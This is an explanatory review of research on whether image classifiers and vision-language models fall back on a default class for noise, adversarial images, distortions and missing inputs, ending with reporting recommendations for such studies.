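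Borji also compared detectors for unfamiliar inputs, using thresholds that falsely flagged 5% of ordinary images. A detector based on the network's confidence flagged 53% of house numbers, but none of the images from an ordinary PGD attack and none of the altered photographs. A detector that measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training data flagged 70% of house numbers, 98% of the PGD images and 100% of the altered photographs. But when the attacker took this second detector into account, its detection rate for altered photographs fell to zero, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

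Recent results with extra outputs are mixed. *Drainage* (2025) adds an output for uncertain inputs and tests it on classes left out of training. The chance of ranking an unknown image as less familiar than a known one rose from 67.3% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 91.0% to 92.3% on house numbers. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) found that a "garbage" class for videos was highly sensitive to the dataset and network. The paper suggests that the class memorised background scenes from its training examples instead of learning a general idea of an unknown action.

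### When a default label matters

Suppose a wildlife camera takes 100,000 pictures, of which 500 show frogs, and a faulty sensor fills another 2,000 with static. If the classifier's default class is "frog", it will label about 2,500 pictures "frog", and four in five of those labels will be wrong. Treating every "frog" prediction as "unknown" would discard the real frogs along with the static. A network trained to put this kind of static in a null class would separate the two.

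A default label does little harm if nobody acts on it, or if its confidence is low enough for a threshold to reject it. It can be useful if the default is a cautious action, as in the networks of Kang and colleagues that abstain. It is dangerous when its confidence is high. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, even a confidence threshold of 80% would probably accept much of the smoothed noise.

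A fixed default class is easier to monitor than scattered errors. If a noise test shows that the network labels static "frog", an operator can treat a sudden rise in "frog" predictions as a possible sensor fault. This check would miss an attack that spreads its images over many classes, or an unfamiliar animal that the network confidently labels "deer".

Designers can measure this gap by leaving whole kinds of unfamiliar input out of the null class's training data and testing on them separately. For the wildlife camera, they might train the null class on static and photographs of vehicles, then test it on blank frames, unknown animals and attacks made directly against the finished network. A high rejection rate on new static would be weak evidence that the network also rejects these untrained kinds of input.

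## Datasets and models where the explanation weakens

Most published label counts come from ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. With other datasets, other distortions or newer models, unfamiliar inputs may spread over several classes or fall into one class that depends on the details of the test.

### Noise on four small datasets

The claim that noise goes mostly to one class looks weakest on notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in many fonts. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer trained the same small convolutional network on notMNIST and on three other datasets with images of the same size. They gave each trained network 600,000 images of random black and white pixels. Each pixel had a 1% chance of being white in the first tenth of the images, and this chance rose by 10 percentage points with each further tenth, up to 91%.

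| Dataset | Rarest noise label | Images with that label | Network's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6 | 198 | 99.03% | 95.93% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | class 8 | 272 | 94.79% | 81.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | sneaker | 12 | 92.16% | 75.31% |
| notMNIST (letters) | J | 3,950 | 88.62% | 10.47% |

An equal split would put 60,000 images in each class, so the split is far from equal even on notMNIST. But if all ten classes there received at least 3,950 images, the count for the rarest label, no class can have received more than 94% of the total. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 99.7% on MNIST and 99.98% on Fashion-MNIST. The network therefore didn't put nearly all the notMNIST noise images in one class, though one class may still have received more than half.

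The way the noise was generated may explain part of the spread. At the 1% level, an image is black with about eight white dots, and at 91% it is mostly white. A network that treats all noise of the same brightness alike could still have a different default class at each of the ten levels. Separate counts for each level would show whether it does.

The researchers used the noise responses to copy the networks. They trained a second network, with almost the same architecture, to reproduce the first one's outputs on noise, then tested it on real images it had never seen. If the original had given every noise image the same output, the copy could only have learned to repeat that output and would have scored about 10%. The MNIST copy scored 95.93%, so the outputs must have contained a lot of information about digits.

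However, the copies learned from all ten probabilities for each image, and the labels served only to give images with rare labels more weight in training. Very uneven labels contain little information. The CIFAR-10 network that labelled 49,971 of 50,000 noise images "frog" supplied less than 400 bits of label information in total, or about 50 bytes. The probabilities from a network with a clear default class can still reveal much of what it has learned, so successful copying is weak evidence against a default class. It is better evidence against the idea that the network recognises nothing in noise. Even if "8" is always the most probable digit, the probabilities of the other digits must vary with the arrangement of the pixels in ways that reflect what the network learned from real digits.

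The noise labels were spread most evenly on notMNIST, yet the copy did no better than guessing and put the vast majority of real letters in a single class. Evenly spread labels therefore don't guarantee informative outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, rare labels seem to have reduced the copy's accuracy. Only 12 noise images were labelled "sneaker", and the copy labelled most real footwear "sandal".

The type of noise made a large difference in a shorter test on MNIST with 60,000 images of each type. Uniform noise produced a copy with 11.72% accuracy, and independent black and white pixels produced one with 76.58%. Noise from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets, produced a copy with 98.02% accuracy, one point below the original. Neighbouring pixels in an Ising image influence each other, so they form blotches instead of fine static. Averaging weakens blotches less than static, which probably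 gives the network more to respond to.

### Distortions with their own favourite class

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) applied 22 strong distortions to ImageNet photographs to imitate the tricks people use to get banned pictures past automatic filters. They grouped 207 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "clock" and "elephant", and examined the errors of a ResNet-50.

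Some distortions only made existing confusions, such as dog with bear, more common. Others sent a large share of images to one class, which depended on the distortion. Shrinking the photograph into a slanted shape on a black background produced many "clock" predictions, and redrawing it in the style of a texture produced many "elephant" predictions. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that the slanted picture looks like a clock on a wall, and that some of the textures are grey like elephant skin.

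These results count against the conclusion that a network has one class for everything it fails to recognise, because the distortion appears to add a feature of the predicted class. People could also still recognise the objects in the photographs. For each distortion, the researchers looked at 50 examples and accepted at most two in which they could not make out the object.

The scoring may have exaggerated the pattern. To score a broad class, the researchers averaged the probabilities of its members, and "dog" has 109 members while "clock" has three. If the network gives dog breeds a combined probability of 30% and clocks a combined 1%, "dog" scores 0.28% and "clock" scores 0.33%, so the prediction is "clock". An uncertain network will therefore tend to predict a small class. This can't be the whole explanation, because "airplane" and "cleaver" have only one member each and would benefit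 even more, and because the favoured class changed with the distortion.

Training on the distortions can also remove most of the errors. When the researchers trained a vision transformer on 19 of the distortions, its accuracy on each rose above 90%. Accuracy clearly improved on only two of the three held-out distortions, so the network had learned to handle particular distortions better than distortion in general.

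### Attacks that draw the target class

An image that looks like static after a strong attack fits the idea of a fallback class, since a person recognises nothing in it either. On some networks, strong attacks produce images that don't look like static. These include networks made by adversarial training, which uses attacked images with their correct labels, and by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input.

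*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports targeted attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network, an adversarially trained one and a smoothed one, all with an L2 budget of 40. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so this budget lets an attacker change every value by about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 26 brightness levels.

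The attack left a grainy version of the original photograph on the ordinary network, but on the other two the attacked image took on visible features of the target class. With more noise in the smoothing, the attack tended to produce one coherent object, while with less it scattered parts of the object around the image. The researchers also started from random images with roughly the colours and layout of a class. The results resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes.

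The attacks were targeted, so they can't show whether an untargeted attack on a robust network would send most images to one class. They do weaken the catch-all explanation for such a result, because if an attack has made an image look like a solar dish, "solar dish" is a reasonable label rather than a default. The resemblance is a matter of judgement, because Kaur and colleagues present example images without ratings from independent viewers.

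Noise tests on smoothed networks also need more careful interpretation. The main network in this study was trained on photographs with added Gaussian noise, so Gaussian noise was closer to its training data than to an ordinary network's.

### One perturbation, many classes

A single perturbation shared by many images can send them to different classes, although universal perturbations often send most images to one. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) enlarged CIFAR-10 images for an ImageNet ResNet-50, gave each image a random target among the 1,000 classes, and searched for one perturbation that would send every image to its own target. For batches of up to about 160 images, the search succeeded on every image within 200 steps. The perturbations were large compared with the usual budget of 8/255.

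The search worked about equally well on images of random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the photographs. This is surprising because networks often give such noise images almost identical features and the same label. Adding the same pattern to about a hundred of these images can make the network assign each one to a different class. The network must therefore respond at least slightly differently to different noise images, even when it gives them the same label.

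Fort uses the number of images to estimate how many regions of confident classification surround an image. Suppose there are $N$ such regions, and the classes they contain are unrelated from one image to the next. With $C$ classes, a perturbation has a chance of $1/C^n$ of giving $n$ images exactly the targets the attacker wants. For one of the $N$ to work, we need roughly

$$N \cdot \frac{1}{C^n} \geq 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \geq C^n$$

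With 100 images and 1,000 classes, $N$ is at least $10^{300}$. This estimate assumes that the classes are unrelated, which is crude because universal perturbations show that nearby regions can share a class across many images. It still suggests that the space around a photograph contains many classes.

An attacker can also make the label change in any chosen order as the perturbation gets stronger. One pattern changed an airplane image to class 111 when added once, class 222 when added twice, and so on up to class 555 when added five times. Another kept a bird image in the class "nematode" at every strength from 1 to 60, and the label lasted until about 160.

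FGSM and PGD don't search for perturbations like these, so strong untargeted attacks could still favour one class. But the experiment rules out one possible reason, that the model predicts only one class once an image is far enough from real photographs.

### Adding noise to an attacked image

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) found something resembling a fallback class when they added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to ordinary and attacked images and counted the labels of the noisy copies. In one example, VGG16 labelled an attacked image of a goldfinch "indigo bunting". As the noise grew, that label quickly disappeared, "goldfinch" returned briefly, and then other classes took over. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the most common label among the noisy copies of an attacked image was often neither the original class nor the attacker's target. The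 paper calls this third label a "background class".

At high noise levels little remains of the picture, so the background class may be the network's default class for that noise. Testing the same network on noise would check this. Either way, the result counts against the claim that attacks and noise end in the same class. If the attack had already put the goldfinch in the default class, adding noise would not have moved it to another. This objection applies only to small, targeted attacks, because a strong untargeted attack might reach the default class.

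The networks also differed in how stable the attacked label was under noise. Bell and colleagues measured this by increasing the noise until fewer than 70% of the noisy copies kept the image's label. The table gives the average standard deviation of the noise at that point. The two one-layer networks differ in the penalty on large weights during training.

| Network | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
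|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, weak penalty | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| MNIST, one layer, strong penalty | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.793 | 0.093 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

On the one-layer networks, it took more noise to change the predicted class of an attacked digit than that of a real one. An attack on these networks had to change the image more to succeed, especially under the strong penalty, and the attacked image apparently ended up well inside the wrong class. On the larger networks, a little noise was enough to undo the attack. An attacked image can therefore be deep inside a class for one network and close to the edge for another trained on the same digits, and a result from a one-layer network may not hold for a deep one.

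### Fifty-six versions of one architecture

The way a network is trained can change how it treats unfamiliar inputs, even if the architecture and training photographs stay the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in their training recipes. They tested 21 methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs on eight datasets, which included digits, clothing and artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

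The combination of recipe and detection method accounted for 21% of the variation in the scores, far more than either did alone. Detection improved with accuracy on ordinary photographs up to the standard recipe's 76.19%, then became slightly worse at higher accuracies. Recipes that train on mixtures of photographs, such as MixUp and CutMix, narrowed the range of the highest logits, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. A preliminary check on vision transformers agreed with the main findings.

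Krumpl and colleagues measured detection and did not count predicted labels, so they don't show that the default class changes with the training recipe. But on noise, a small gap between logits can decide the label for every image, and a recipe that reshapes the logits could easily reverse that gap. The claim that ResNet-50 labels noise "window screen" is therefore about one set of weights.

### Models that answer in words

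Universal perturbations concentrate the predictions of a vision transformer with a fixed list of classes in much the same way as those of a convolutional network. With CLIP-style models, the user supplies a short description of each class, and the model picks the one that best matches the image. The default class may therefore change with the descriptions, and adding "random static" to the list might be enough to remove it.

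Published counts of the labels CLIP gives to noise seem to be rare. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) used 1.3 million Gaussian noise images to study the internal features of a CLIP vision transformer. The study cut the noise off at three standard deviations and rescaled it to between 0 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.16, little more than half that of uniform noise.

Some of the clearest fallback answers come from vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) asked such models to steer a simulated car by choosing STOP, SLOW, STRAIGHT, LEFT or RIGHT. They gave each model 144 real frames, then replaced every frame with plain grey or random noise, or removed the frames.

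Qwen2.5-VL-72B returned STOP in all 432 cases without a real frame. It also returned STOP for 57 of the real frames, usually those with a car close ahead. MiniCPM-V-4.5 also returned STOP whenever it had no real frame, but never for a real frame, returning SLOW for 142 of those and STRAIGHT for two. For this model, STOP worked like a separate class for unusable input, although nobody had trained the model to use it that way for this task. Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner returned SLOW for grey frames and STOP for noise.

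There are good reasons not to treat STOP as equivalent to "frog". Stopping is the sensible choice for a driver who can't see, and Qwen and MiniCPM output STOP even with no image, so the written instructions were enough to produce it. The instructions also affect how often a model repeats one action. In a smaller test, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of Qwen's most common action from 37% to 96%. De Curtò and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks, so their evidence covers only the part of the argument about unfamiliar inputs.

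Models agree less on questions about the content of a picture. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked seven models which of four things was visible in an image, without attaching the image. Four models chose "a person's arm", one chose "building", and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "a purple and white striped wall". Qwen-Max answered with a red and white striped wall, which was not one of the options. A single question can't establish a default answer, but it shows that models can give different answers when the same image is missing.

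Some of these invented answers are also too accurate to come from a constant fallback. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that Asadi and colleagues found that models confidently answer questions about missing images and are often correct. To answer correctly that often, a model must use clues in the question.

A model that invents an answer may still have detected that the image is missing. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of nine vision-language models. In the best layer of every model, a classifier could tell blank images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy. The information that the image is missing is therefore available inside the model, whether or not it affects the answer. In these models, failing to recognise anything and giving a default answer can happen separately, whereas the catch-all explanation treats them as one event.

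### What to report before claiming a catch-all class

A study of a new dataset should report at least the following, with noise and attacks tested on the same trained weights.

1. The exact weights and training recipe, with results from at least three training seeds.
2. The recipe and full label counts for each kind of noise, including at least one kind with correlated pixels.
3. The untargeted attack's norm, step size, number of steps and starting points, with a full confusion table at several budgets (all below 0.5 if the norm is L-infinity).
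4. The default-class rate and its baseline, leaving out images that really belong to the default class.
5. The labels for blank images, unrelated photographs and at least one strong distortion that isn't noise.

Models that answer in words need further controls. Researchers should repeat identical inputs, since Kimi-K3 gave the same answer to the same driving frame only 21% of the time. They should also vary the prompt, include a condition with no image, and count refusals and unreadable answers separately. For one of the models that de Curtò and colleagues tested, unreadable answers accounted for the entire difference between blank and real frames. Their software could not read 54 of 144 answers for blank frames and one of 144 for real frames.
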